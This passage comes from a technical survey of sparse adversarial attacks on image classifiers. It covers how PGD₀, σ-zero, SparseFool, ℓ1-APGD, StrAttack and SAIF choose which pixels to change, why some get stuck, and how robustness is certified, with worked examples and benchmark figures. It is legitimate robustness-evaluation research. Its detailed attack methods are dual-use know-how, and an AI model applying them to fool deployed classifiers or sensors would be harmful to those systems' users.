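1. Start from the original image or, on a restart, from a random point.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value.
3. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, multiply it by the step size and add it to the image.
4. Clip every pixel to its bounds, compute the gains, keep the κ pixels with the largest gains and return all the others to their original colours.
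5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.

In their comparison of attacks, Croce and Hein used 20 iterations and 10 random restarts. The sign step of ordinary PGD would work badly here because, starting from zero, it moves every entry by the same amount, so nearly all the rows would tie when the projection ranks them. A normalised gradient step moves a pixel further when the loss is more sensitive to it.

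PGD₀ did well on small images. On 500 CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels, an ordinarily trained network had a robust accuracy of 7.0% against PGD₀ with a limit of 10 pixels. Its robust accuracy was 57.0% against SparseFool, an earlier attack that minimises the sum of absolute changes instead of the pixel count, and 2.2% against CornerSearch, also by Croce and Hein. For one row limit, PGD₀ took 0.19 seconds per image, compared with 1.0 for SparseFool and 3.6 for CornerSearch.

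On larger images, the ranking of the two attacks reversed. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine, and its images have 50,176 pixels each. With a limit of 100 pixels, PGD₀ succeeded on 39.3% of the images and SparseFool on 49.4%. The test used only 89 images, so the gap is nine images.

Later attacks are much stronger than either. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) compares them on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 20 pixels, giving PGD₀ 300 iterations and 5 restarts. Its strongest evaluation, sparse-AutoAttack, runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the paper's models.

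| Model | No attack | SparseFool | PGD₀ | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9 | 17.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Trained against changes of limited Euclidean length | 89.8 | 55.0 | 17.2 | 4.9 |
| Trained against changes with a limited sum of absolute values | 76.2 | 60.8 | 37.1 | 16.8 |
| Trained against PGD₀ | 77.5 | 62.8 | 56.0 | 2.4 |

The model trained against PGD₀ looks the most robust of the four when tested with PGD₀, so an evaluator who relied on that attack would choose it, even though sparse-AutoAttack fools it on nearly every image.

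*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a similar gap on ImageNet. With a limit of 50 pixels, a standard network's robust accuracy was 48.2% against PGD₀ and 2.6% against sparse-AutoAttack. The step size may explain part of this, because small movements are a particular problem for this kind of attack. PGD₀ normalises the gradient, so the step size fixes the total movement per iteration, here about 471. That averages 0.15 per colour value for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, but only 0.003 for an ImageNet image, which has 150,528.

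### How the support gets stuck

Zhong and Liu write that PGD₀ is very likely to get trapped in local maxima. It can get trapped even when the score is linear and sorting finds the best attack exactly. Suppose row 1 has weights (3, 0, 0, 0) and row 2 has weights (1, 1, 1, 1), with η = 1 and κ = 1. Row 2 is the better choice because it can add 4 to the score, while row 1 can add only 3.

The gradient of a linear score is its weights, so with a step size of 0.1 and no normalisation, the first step from zero gives (0.3, 0, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The gains are 0.09 and 0.04, so the projection keeps row 1 and resets row 2 to zero. In the next round, row 1 grows to 0.6, while row 2 starts from zero again and reaches only 0.1 per entry. Row 1 soon reaches the cap and stays there. Because the projection resets row 2 after every step, row 2 never grows large enough to be kept, however many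 iterations the attack runs.

Bergamaschi and colleagues describe the same problem formally. In their example, an algorithm minimises a loss using at most one nonzero entry and has reached (0, 1), where the gradient is (−4, 0). No small change to the second entry helps, so the point passes the weakest test of optimality, which they call basic feasibility. Raising the first entry would lower the loss, but a step of size α raises that entry only to 4α. The second entry stays at 1, so the projection keeps it unless α is at least 0.25.

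They also define a stronger test, L-stationarity, which requires that a gradient step of size 1/L followed by projection can leave the point unchanged. With a suitable step size, any point that the algorithm converges to passes this test. More poor supports can therefore trap the attack when the step size is smaller.

### Larger steps, restarts and a shrinking limit

In the linear example, a larger step solves the problem. With a step size of 2, rows 1 and 2 become (6, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2). Their gains under the cap are 11 and 12, so the projection keeps row 2 at the first step. If row 1 has already reached the cap, a step size of 3 is enough for row 2 to replace it.

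Large steps can stop PGD from settling when the loss is curved. In the four-output example with a limit of two inputs, A and B together hit the target exactly, but C is the best single input. With a step size of 0.1, PGD first favours C, then settles at B = 0.6 and C = 0.8, with a squared error of 0.4. After that, each step raises A to 0.08 and the projection resets it to zero. A could overtake B only with a step size above 0.75, but above about 0.28 the updates to B and C overshoot and never settle. Even then, A would replace B, although the best pair requires dropping C, because the projection drops the smallest row, which need not be the least useful one.

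A restart can help by starting from a different support. In this example, a run that starts with A = B = 0.5 and C = 0 reaches the exact solution. But the example has only three possible pairs, and even a small image has vastly more supports. A random start needn't include all the right rows, since the projection can still swap some of them, but restarts alone are a weak remedy. The PGD₀ run that left 48.2% of the ImageNet images unbroken had 100 restarts of 100 steps each.

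Restarts work better when the attack also keeps track of how promising the unperturbed rows are. Zhong and Liu tested this on one CIFAR-10 model, starting from PGD₀ without restarts, which left robust accuracy at 49.4%. Storing the choice of pixels separately from their values weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Giving every pixel a continuous score that carries over between iterations lowered it to 33.9%, and randomly resetting the scores whenever the selected pixels stopped changing lowered it to 18.1%.

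Another remedy is to start with a generous row limit and tighten it gradually. If the attack in the four-output example may use all three inputs at first, PGD converges to A = B = 1 and C = 0. Lowering the limit to two then leaves the perturbation unchanged, because C is already zero. The removed rows usually won't be exactly zero, but if PGD runs for a while before the limit tightens, a row is less likely to be dropped because of one early step.

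*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the limit in a similar way. It sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the model's answer is wrong, which forces the attack to use fewer entries, and lowers it while the answer is right. With 1,000 steps on a robust CIFAR-10 model and a limit of 24 colour values, σ-zero succeeded on 77% of images, compared with 38% for PGD₀. With a limit of 100, σ-zero succeeded on almost 100% and PGD₀ on 87%. The improvement can't be attributed to the moving threshold alone, because σ-zero also uses a smooth approximation of the count.

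### Truncating once at the end

The attack can also run without a row limit and then keep only the strongest κ rows, as Liu and colleagues do in their forecasting attack. This avoids discarding any row's progress during the run, and a single run gives perturbations for every κ.

However, PGD computes each row's values for a perturbation that changes all the other rows too. Suppose ten inputs, each in its own row, have the same effect on an output, which the attacker wants to raise by 1. Starting from zero, PGD raises each input by 0.1. Truncating to one row then raises the output by only 0.1, although one input could have produced the full increase if the cap allows a change of 1. Projecting at every step avoids this because the row that is kept continues to grow. Running PGD again on the rows kept after truncation also corrects the values, since once the rows are fixed, the only remaining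 constraint is a box.

A second run can't repair a bad choice of rows, and a row's size after an unrestricted attack may be a poor measure of its importance. With a linear score and a cap of 1 on each entry, a row with weights (3, 3) and a row with weights (1, 1) both end up with the perturbation (1, 1). The projection ranks them equally, although the first adds three times as much to the score.

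Zhong and Liu report that SparseFool and another attack, GreedyFool, become much weaker when their perturbations are projected to a pixel limit afterwards. The SparseFool results in the table above come from this kind of projection, so they understate what SparseFool can do when it can choose how many pixels to change.

### What iterative hard thresholding guarantees

Statisticians use the same algorithm, which they call iterative hard thresholding, to fit models with few nonzero coefficients. They have proved guarantees for it when the loss curves upwards by at least some minimum amount and at most some maximum along any line between two sparse points. Let r be the ratio of the maximum to the minimum.

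Jain, Tewari and Kar (2014), in *On Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for High-dimensional M-Estimation*, prove that, with a suitable step size, the algorithm gets as close as desired to the loss of the best solution with s entries, or does better, provided it can use at least 32r²s entries. Liu and Barber (2018), in *Between hard and soft thresholding*, restate the result to say that a run with κ entries is guaranteed to match only the best solution with κ/(32r²) entries.

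This guarantee is weak for an attacker. Even if the curvature is the same in every direction (r = 1), the algorithm needs 320 entries to be guaranteed to match the best ten-entry attack. With r = 2 it needs 1,280, more than the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 greyscale image. The theorem also does not include a cap on magnitude.

Liu and Barber trace the weakness to the allowed set not being convex. Projecting onto a convex set never removes a part that points towards another allowed point, but projecting onto a row limit can. For example, keeping only the largest entry of (1, 0.9) gives (1, 0), and the discarded 0.9 points towards (0, 1), which is also allowed and may be better. Liu and Barber prove that keeping the largest entries unchanged is not the best rule in the worst case. Rules that also shrink some of the kept entries have stronger guarantees, though these guarantees are still relative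 to a sparser solution.

Deep networks don't meet the theorem's curvature conditions. The attacker maximises the loss, so the theorem applies to the negative of the loss, which would have to curve upwards. A network of ReLU units is linear on each of many small regions of its input space. Within each region, if the attacker's objective is the gap between two class scores, it has no curvature, like the linear score on which small steps failed. If the objective is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and the one PGD₀ maximises, its negative curves downwards or not at all.

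The gradient can change abruptly between regions, and changing a whole pixel often crosses many regions. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the gradient's predicted effect of changing one more pixel with the actual effect. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models. On two of the ImageNet models, changing the pixels with the best predicted effect made the attack slightly worse on average.

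PGD₀ accepts every step without checking whether the loss has improved. The same study tested the effect of this on its own attack, which normally accepts a change only if the loss improves. When the attack accepted every change, robust accuracy was 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points higher, which overstated the models' robustness.

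## Relaxing the constraint to a convex one

PGD₀ gets stuck because its projection keeps resetting every row outside the current support to zero. A convex relaxation avoids this by replacing the allowed set with a larger convex one, in which many rows can be partly changed at once and the perturbation can shift gradually from one row to another. But the attack may finish with more than κ rows changed.

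### From switches to a convex set

The mixed-integer program described earlier gives each row a switch zᵢ that is 0 or 1, and requires |δᵢₜ| ≤ η zᵢ for every entry and Σ zᵢ ≤ κ. The relaxation lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1. If a row's switch is 0.3, each entry in that row can change by up to 0.3η.

We can now remove the switches from the description. Let mᵢ be the largest absolute entry in row i. The row needs a switch of at least mᵢ/η, and a higher setting only uses up more of the limit. Suitable switches therefore exist exactly when

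|δᵢₜ| ≤ η for every entry, and Σᵢ mᵢ ≤ κη.

This set is the convex hull of the original one, the smallest convex set that contains it. The set contains every perturbation that changes at most κ rows, since at most κ of the mᵢ are then nonzero and none exceeds η. The remaining step is to show that every member is an average of perturbations that obey the row limit.

We set zᵢ = mᵢ/η and represent each switch by an interval of length zᵢ, placing the intervals end to end on a line from 0. Their total length is at most κ. We then draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and mark the points u, u + 1, …, u + κ − 1. No interval is longer than 1, so interval i contains one mark with probability zᵢ and otherwise none. The perturbation with δⁱ/zᵢ in each row whose interval contains a mark, and zeros elsewhere, changes at most κ rows and stays within the cap. Averaged over u, its row i is zᵢ · δⁱ/zᵢ = δⁱ, as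 required. For example, with κ = 2, three switches at ⅔ are the average of the three ways to turn two of them fully on.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) prove this result for images in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*. They measure each change as a fraction of the largest possible change in that direction, because the bounds are uneven. On a scale from 0 to 1, a colour value of 0.8 can rise by 0.2 or fall by 0.8, so raising it by 0.1 uses half a switch and lowering it by 0.1 uses an eighth.

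The relaxation restricts the attacker only if the magnitude of the perturbation is capped. Without a cap, any perturbation δ with d rows is the average of d perturbations that each change at most one row, where the i-th has d·δⁱ in row i and zeros elsewhere. The convex hull of the row-sparse perturbations is therefore the whole space. A hijacked sensor that can report any value has no such cap. In attacks on images, the colour range acts as a cap even when there is no other.

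### When the relaxation gives the right answer

A linear score can't be higher at an average of several points than at the best of them, so its maximum over the hull is the same as over the original set, and sorting the rows still finds it. The relaxation also lets PGD make progress in small steps. In the earlier example where PGD got stuck, row 1 could add 3 to the score and row 2 could add 4. On the relaxed set, PGD gives more of the limit to row 1 at first, then gradually transfers all of it to row 2.

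Verification tools use this property. They bound the output of each unit in a network between two linear functions of the input, then find the extremes of those functions over all the perturbations allowed to the attacker. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compute these extremes exactly by adding the κ largest row contributions, as does a later verifier, *FocusBranch* (2026). Without the cap on single entries, the limit on Σ mᵢ alone would give a bound of κ times the largest contribution. With contributions of 5, 1 and 1 and κ = 2, that bound is 10 instead of 6. The sets with and without the cap nevertheless have nearly the same volume when there are many rows. The tighter bounds made an existing exact verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

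With a nonlinear score, the best relaxed perturbation may not correspond to any real attack. One example is a network built from two separate triangles like the one used earlier, with six inputs, six hidden units and η = 1. A real attack has to change two inputs in each triangle, or four in all. But setting all six inputs to 0.5 also brings every hidden unit to zero, and the six largest entries add up to only 3. This satisfies the relaxed limit for κ = 3, although no real attack changes only three rows. Because the score is concave, standard methods solve the relaxed problem quickly, but the solution changes six rows, twice the original limit.

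The relaxed maximum is still an upper bound on what any attack on κ rows can achieve, so it can supply a certificate, as an exact solver's bounds do. But gradient steps on a neural network are not guaranteed to find that maximum or an upper bound on it.

### The ℓ1 norm, the group norm and shrinkage

When each row is a single number, Σ mᵢ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) gives the corresponding result for penalties. When no entry exceeds 1 in magnitude, the ℓ1 norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds the number of nonzero entries.

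For rows with several entries, attacks more often use the group norm, the sum of the rows' Euclidean lengths. *Convex Relaxation for Combinatorial Penalties* (2012) derives it as a relaxation of the number of groups touched. By the same argument as above, the group norm also describes the hull if the attacker's cap applies to the length of each row instead of to each entry. The table covers the two pixel perturbations compared earlier.

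| Perturbation | Rows | ℓ1 norm | Group norm | Sum of largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 0.2 in each of three channels | 1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Three pixels, 0.2 in the red channel only | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The ℓ1 norm is the same for both, so unlike the other two norms, it does not favor concentrating the changes in one pixel.

An attack can impose a limit on one of these norms or add it to the objective as a penalty. With a group penalty, each gradient step produces a matrix y, and the attack then looks for the δ that minimises

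½‖δ − y‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖δⁱ‖.

Both terms split into one part per row, and the solution is

δⁱ = max(0, 1 − λ/‖yⁱ‖) · yⁱ.

Each row longer than λ keeps its direction and becomes shorter by λ, and the rest become exactly zero. With λ = 1, row lengths of 5, 3 and 0.5 become 4, 2 and 0. Replacing the penalty with ½ Σ‖δⁱ‖² would instead halve every row, giving 2.5, 1.5 and 0.25, because the slope of a squared length shrinks in proportion to the row's length. The slope of the length itself stays at 1 until the row reaches zero.

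### What the relaxation loses, and how to repair it

A perturbation can satisfy the relaxed limit and still change many rows. For example, if ten rows each have a largest entry of 0.2η, those entries sum to 2η, which meets the relaxed limit for κ = 2. Keeping only two of those rows leaves a fifth of the total change, which may no longer be enough to fool the model.

Shrinkage also weakens the rows that matter. In the example above, the first row lost a fifth of its length and the second a third, though the purpose of the penalty was to remove the third row. (Non-convex penalties, covered in the next section, shrink long rows less.)

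The fix is to use the relaxation only to choose the rows. The attack keeps the nonzero rows it has found, cuts them to κ if necessary, then drops the penalty and optimises again on those rows under the cap alone. Xu and colleagues do this in a refined version of their attack, which fixes all entries below a threshold at zero and optimises the rest without the group penalty.

As with truncated PGD perturbations, re-optimising can't repair a bad choice of rows, and here that choice can depend on λ. In the four-output example, where the best pair of inputs is A and B, minimising half the squared error plus λ times the ℓ1 norm gives these results:

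| λ | A | B | C | Two largest | Squared error after re-optimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A and B | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | B and C | 0.4 |

No positive λ makes A and B the only inputs with nonzero changes. The stronger penalty meets the row limit by leaving exactly two inputs, but they are the wrong two. It's therefore worth trying several weights and re-optimising the support from each, instead of stopping at the first weight that meets the limit.

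### SparseFool and ℓ1-APGD

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, look for a perturbation with a small ℓ1 norm that changes a classifier's answer. They treat the decision boundary, where the answer changes, as nearly flat close to the image. The attack works as follows:

1. Run an earlier attack, DeepFool, to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. Use the gradient there to approximate the boundary by a plane, which gives one weight per colour value.
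3. Change the colour value with the largest weight just enough to reach the plane, and clip it to the valid range.
4. If clipping stopped it short of the plane, move on to the next largest weight.
5. If the model's answer is still the same once the plane is reached, start again from the new image.

Clipping inside the loop is important to the attack's success. A simpler version that ignored the colour range fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet image by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but clipping its finished images cut the success rate to 13%. SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks every time, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of pixels and taking an average of 5 to 10 seconds per image.

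Even for a linear classifier, though, the perturbation with the smallest ℓ1 norm may not change the fewest values. Suppose the attacker must raise a score by 1.8. One colour value has weight 3 but can rise by only 0.1, while another has weight 2 and can rise by 0.9. Changing the second alone is enough. SparseFool starts with the larger weight, gains 0.3 and must then also raise the second value by 0.75. The total change is smaller, 0.85 instead of 0.9, but it involves two values instead of one. Sorting by weight times the largest allowed increase would have put the second value first, and no other change would have been needed.

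On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed a median of 1.07% and 1.27% of the pixels on two networks. The "one-pixel attack" is an evolutionary search, which Modas and colleagues extended to more pixels when one was not enough. It needed only 0.15% and 0.20%, but it took between 200 and 300 times as long, and they ran it on only 100 images. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the one-pixel attack changed 9.43% of the pixels and SparseFool changed 1.66%, so neither attack reliably finds the minimum.

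Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, instead fix a limit ε on the ℓ1 norm and maximise the loss within it. Their attack, ℓ1-APGD, is a form of PGD whose main improvement is in the projection. Earlier attacks projected onto the ℓ1 limit first and then clipped the result to the valid colour range, which can leave part of the allowed change unused. Suppose two colour values can each change by at most 0.5, the ℓ1 limit is 0.8, and a gradient step gives changes of 1.5 and 0.6. Projecting onto the ℓ1 limit gives 0.8 and 0, and clipping reduces this to 0.5 and 0. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is 0.5 and 0.3, which uses the full 0.8. The attack finds this point by subtracting one common threshold, here 0.3, from both changes and clipping the results. Sorting is enough to find the threshold, so the exact projection takes about as much computation as the approximate one.

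The colour range also affects the best direction for a step. Under the ℓ1 limit alone, the steepest step changes only one colour value. With the range included, that value soon reaches its bound and the step has to change others too. For random images, Croce and Hein calculate that this step changes more than 2ε values on average over a reasonable range of ε. Their attack changes a fifth of all the values in its first steps and reduces the number as it goes. It also lowers its ℓ1 limit from 3ε to 2ε and then to ε, much like the shrinking row limit that helped PGD.

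With ε = 12 and 100 iterations, ℓ1-APGD beat every competing attack on eleven of the twelve CIFAR-10 models. On one typical model, it reduced robust accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE, an earlier attack based on PGD. On the twelfth model, whose gradients are misleading, an attack that uses no gradients did much better.

Robustness to ℓ1 perturbations implies robustness under a sufficiently small row limit. No colour value can change by more than 1, so changing at most twelve values gives a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of at most 12. A model that truly withstands every perturbation with ε = 12 therefore also withstands any change to twelve colour values, or to four whole pixels. But a successful attack with ε = 12 may have changed hundreds of values, so it does not show that changing twelve would be enough.

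### StrAttack and SAIF

StrAttack, by Xu and colleagues, adds the group norm and the squared length of the perturbation to the attack loss, caps the perturbation and keeps the image within the valid colour range. Each of these has a simple update, but no simple formula covers them all at once. The attack therefore uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) on four copies of the perturbation. In each round it scales one copy down to reduce the squared length, clips another to its bounds and applies row shrinkage to a third. It updates the fourth with a gradient step that lowers the loss and moves it towards the other three. ADMM also keeps a running total of the differences between the copies and uses it to pull them together.

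When attacks on CIFAR-10 had to produce a particular wrong label, StrAttack changed an average of 487 of the 3,072 colour values, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises Euclidean length, changed 2,956. Both always succeeded when the target label was chosen at random. When Xu and colleagues truncated the Carlini–Wagner perturbations to as few changes as StrAttack made, only 6.7% still worked, so the group penalty does more than remove entries from a dense perturbation. But 487 colour values means at least 162 pixels, far above the limits of 10 or 20 pixels used to test PGD₀. One reason may be that StrAttack also penalises squared length, which favours spreading a change over many entries and so works against the group penalty.

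*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) keeps the switches but lets each take any value between 0 and 1. It multiplies a capped perturbation by a mask with one switch for each colour value, and limits the sum of the mask to κ. It optimises both the perturbation and the mask with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection. In each round, the algorithm uses the gradient to find the best corner of the allowed set, which for the mask has up to κ switches fully on, and moves part of the way towards it. The new mask is a weighted average of two allowed masks, so it is also allowed. *SAIF* takes this step from *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021), which uses it to find the pixels most relevant to a network's decision.

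Averaging can also make SAIF exceed the row limit. If two rounds choose different corners, the mask can have 2κ nonzero switches. A switch that is on in one round and off in every later round shrinks but never returns to zero, because each step moves the mask only part of the way to the new corner. Tight limits may make this worse. In a regression experiment on random data over a similar set, *Efficient Quadratic Corrections for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2025) found that reaching the optimum required blending more corners when the limit was smaller.

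Imtiaz and colleagues report that, with a limit of 100 colour values and no cap on the size of each change beyond the colour range, SAIF fooled an Inception-v3 network on every ImageNet image. GreedyFool managed 35.3% and SparseFool 32.1%. When each change was capped at 10 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, SAIF needed a limit of 3,000 to fool the network on every image. But their published algorithm has no final step that cuts the mask to κ entries. The shares of changed values they report, such as 1.12%, are κ divided by the number of values in the image, so they don't show how many values the attack changed. Anyone who uses SAIF to measure robustness under a row limit should count the nonzero rows of its output, truncate them if there are too many, and re-optimise before testing the model.

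### Why recovery guarantees from compressed sensing do not carry over

Part of the ℓ1 norm's appeal comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of linear measurements. Under suitable conditions, minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers the sparsest solution exactly, and Modas and colleagues cite such results when they introduce their relaxation. The conditions require, roughly, that any small group of columns in the measurement matrix be close to orthogonal, which excludes the matrices that make sparse least squares NP-hard.

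Engineers who design a measuring device can often meet these conditions, for instance by taking random measurements, but an attacker has to use the model's matrix as it is. Neighbouring pixels often have similar effects on a classifier, as do related series on a forecast. The four-output example violates the conditions because C overlaps with both A and B, and the ℓ1 penalty never isolates the right pair in that example.

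The theorems also assume that a sparse signal produced the measurements, but there is no guarantee that changing a few rows can produce the forecast an attacker wants. With a classifier, the flat boundary in SparseFool is a single linear equation, which many different sparse perturbations can satisfy. A network is also only approximately linear near the original input, whereas a sparse attack usually makes large changes. Modas and colleagues acknowledge that their solution is often suboptimal and say that it may be optimal when the image is very close to the boundary.

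### How concentrated ℓ1 perturbations really are

Two studies from 2026 measured how ℓ1 and related attacks distribute their changes. One of them, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026), uses effective support, which is the squared ℓ1 norm of the perturbation divided by its squared ℓ2 norm. This equals the number of changed entries when they all change by the same magnitude, and is lower otherwise.

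On CIFAR-10, successful ℓ1-APGD perturbations with an ℓ1 norm of at most 4 had a median effective support of 37. On ImageNet, with a norm of at most 20, the median was 215. If each colour value can change by up to 1, these ℓ1 limits are the relaxed versions of limits of 4 and 20 changed values. A typical perturbation therefore changed at least nine times as many values as the sparse limit allows on CIFAR-10, and at least ten times as many on ImageNet.

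Shirian and colleagues then capped the change to each colour value without changing the ℓ1 limit. They tested three attacks on six combinations of dataset and ordinarily trained model. In all 18 cases, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate, with a median of 97%. At those caps, the largest change typically fell by 80% and the effective support nearly tripled. These attacks evidently don't depend on a few large changes, so an ℓ1 limit is a poor substitute for a row limit.

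The cap has to be part of the optimisation. On CIFAR-10, one attack's success rate was 3.8% when its finished perturbations were clipped to a cap of 16/255, compared with 91.9% when it optimised under the cap from the start.

Results on adversarially trained models were more mixed. On two models trained against small changes to every pixel, ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success rate at every cap tested, while SLIDE kept at least 95% of its success rate at a cap of 4/255 on one model and 64/255 on the other. Whether an attack needs concentrated changes therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

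Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied the norm. The ℓp norm raises each absolute entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so p = 1 gives the ℓ1 norm and p = 2 the Euclidean length. They set the strength of every attack so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. Sparsity, judged by two measures of how unevenly the change is distributed, peaked near p = 1.3 rather than p = 1. They attribute this mainly to switching algorithms, from ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 to a Frank-Wolfe attack at all larger values. The peak is therefore weak evidence that p = 1.3 is better for sparse attacks. Both measures also give little weight to tiny changes, whereas a row limit counts every changed row in full, however small the change.

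When Duhme and colleagues counted every changed pixel, attacks with p near 1 altered almost the whole image on adversarially trained models. These attacks may have changed more pixels than they needed to, so the count doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. In Zhong and Liu's tests, sparse-AutoAttack needed no more than 20 pixels to fool a different adversarially trained model on nearly every image.

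## Approximating the row count and learning a mask

The ℓ1 and group norms grow with the size of each change, so an attack that minimises them often makes small changes in many rows. The number of changed rows doesn't depend on the size of the changes, but it has no useful gradient. Some attacks therefore minimise a smooth function that approximates this count more closely than a norm does. Others split the perturbation into values and a mask, which has one on/off switch per row, and learn the two together.

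### A differentiable count

The attack σ-zero, which also uses the moving threshold described earlier, replaces the number of nonzero entries with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive constant. An entry of zero adds nothing to this sum, and an entry much larger than √σ adds almost 1. For δ = (1, 0.1, 0), which has two nonzero entries, the sum and its slopes are:

| σ | Approximate count | Slope at the entry 1 | Slope at the entry 0.1 |
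|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 1.65 |
| 0.001 | 1.9 | 0.002 | 1.65 |
| 0.00001 | 2.0 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |

With σ = 0.1, the approximation barely counts the smaller entry, and minimising it also shrinks the larger one. With σ = 0.001, the count is nearly right, and minimising it shrinks almost only the entry of 0.1, which is easier to remove. With σ = 0.00001, the count is almost exact, but the function is so flat at both entries that its gradient is of little use. Cinà and colleagues use 0.001 for every model and dataset.

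The row version replaces each entry with the length of a row:

Σᵢ ‖δⁱ‖² / (‖δⁱ‖² + σ).

With σ = 0.001, the row version gives 0.99 for a single pixel changed by 0.2 in all three channels, and 2.93 for three pixels changed by 0.2 in the red channel. The entry version gives 2.93 for both. In the row version, changing another entry in a row that has already changed a lot adds almost nothing, as with the real row count.

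### How σ-zero reaches exact zeros

σ-zero looks for the fewest changes that fool the model. It minimises a loss plus the approximate count divided by the number of entries. The loss is zero if the model's answer is wrong. Otherwise it is 1 plus the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest. Since the second term is always below 1, every successful perturbation has a lower total than every unsuccessful one, and the user doesn't have to choose a weight for the count.

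Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the total and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the image to the valid colour range.
3. Set every change below the moving threshold to zero, then adjust the threshold.
4. Save the perturbation if it is the sparsest successful one so far.

The normalisation in step 1 matters most once the attack has fooled the model. The loss then has no gradient, leaving only the gradient of the approximate count divided by the number of entries (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). Without normalisation, the perturbation would hardly change. In the example with σ = 0.001, the normalised gradient is about (0.001, 1, 0), so a step of 0.1 removes the second entry and leaves the first at 0.9999.

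A step usually doesn't land exactly on zero. Near zero, the approximate count behaves like δ²/σ, whose slope approaches zero as the entry does, so small entries shrink without reaching zero. The slope is also zero at zero, so the count doesn't keep the attack from making tiny changes to untouched entries. When Cinà and colleagues tested the parts of their attack separately, the approximate count alone led to small changes in every colour value; the threshold produces the exact zeros. They support the combination with experiments rather than a proof of convergence.

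The table gives the median number of colour values changed and the mean time per image for σ-zero and its two closest competitors, FMN and BB-adv. FMN is a fast attack designed for several norms. BB-adv starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves back towards the original.

| Model | σ-zero | FMN | BB-adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 11 (0.7 s) | 26 (0.6 s) | 16 (4.7 s) |
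| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 changes | 32 (0.4 s) | 52 (0.2 s) | 34 (5.3 s) |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 (1.2 s) | 12 (0.7 s) | 7 (232 s) |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 23 (5.7 s) | 58 (4.3 s) | 31 (178 s) |

σ-zero is nearly as fast as FMN and finds sparser perturbations than BB-adv, which takes far longer, especially on ImageNet. The results are for single colour values, though. To measure robustness under a row limit, an evaluator would need the row version of the count and a threshold that removes whole rows.

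### Penalties that leave large rows alone

A non-convex penalty can produce exact zeros without a separate threshold. As with the group penalty, the attack takes a gradient step to reach a matrix y and then minimises ½‖δ − y‖² plus λ times the penalty. For three rows of one number each and λ = 1, the results are:

| Penalty | y = 5 | y = 3 | y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
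| Square root of the absolute value | 4.77 | 2.70 | 0 |
| Number of nonzero rows | 5 | 3 | 0 |

All three penalties remove the smallest row, but the square root shrinks the larger rows less than the absolute value does, and the count leaves them unchanged.

*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) penalises the row count directly. Its rule uses the same gain as the projection in PGD₀, but keeps every row whose gain exceeds a threshold proportional to λ, rather than a fixed number of rows. It sets all other rows to exactly zero.

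The difficulty is choosing the weight λ. The homotopy attack starts with λ so large that almost nothing changes. After optimising the perturbation, it repeatedly lowers λ and optimises again from the previous result, until the model gives the wrong answer. A small reduction in λ can add many new entries at once, so the attack also limits how many it adds per round. On ImageNet, this limit and a step for escaping poor solutions cut the average number of changed colour values from 16,343 to 2,889.

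To detect a poor solution, the attack computes the average size of the changes it has made. If the average is well below the magnitude cap, the attack could make larger changes to the entries it has already altered, so it optimises the values of those entries alone and temporarily adds new ones more slowly. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 0.05, the homotopy attack changed 165 colour values on average, by 0.048 each. StrAttack, the earlier attack based on the group norm, had a similar largest change but altered 546 values by an average of 0.015.

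Zhu and colleagues also tested a group version of the attack, in which each group was a region of the image. It succeeded every time, changing an average of 5.5 out of 80 groups on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 out of 423 on ImageNet. The attack seems to have favoured large regions. Each changed region on CIFAR-10 contained at least 30 altered pixels on average, although an average region has only about 13 pixels. Counting groups naturally leads to this, because a large region counts the same as a small one and gives the attacker more pixels to change.

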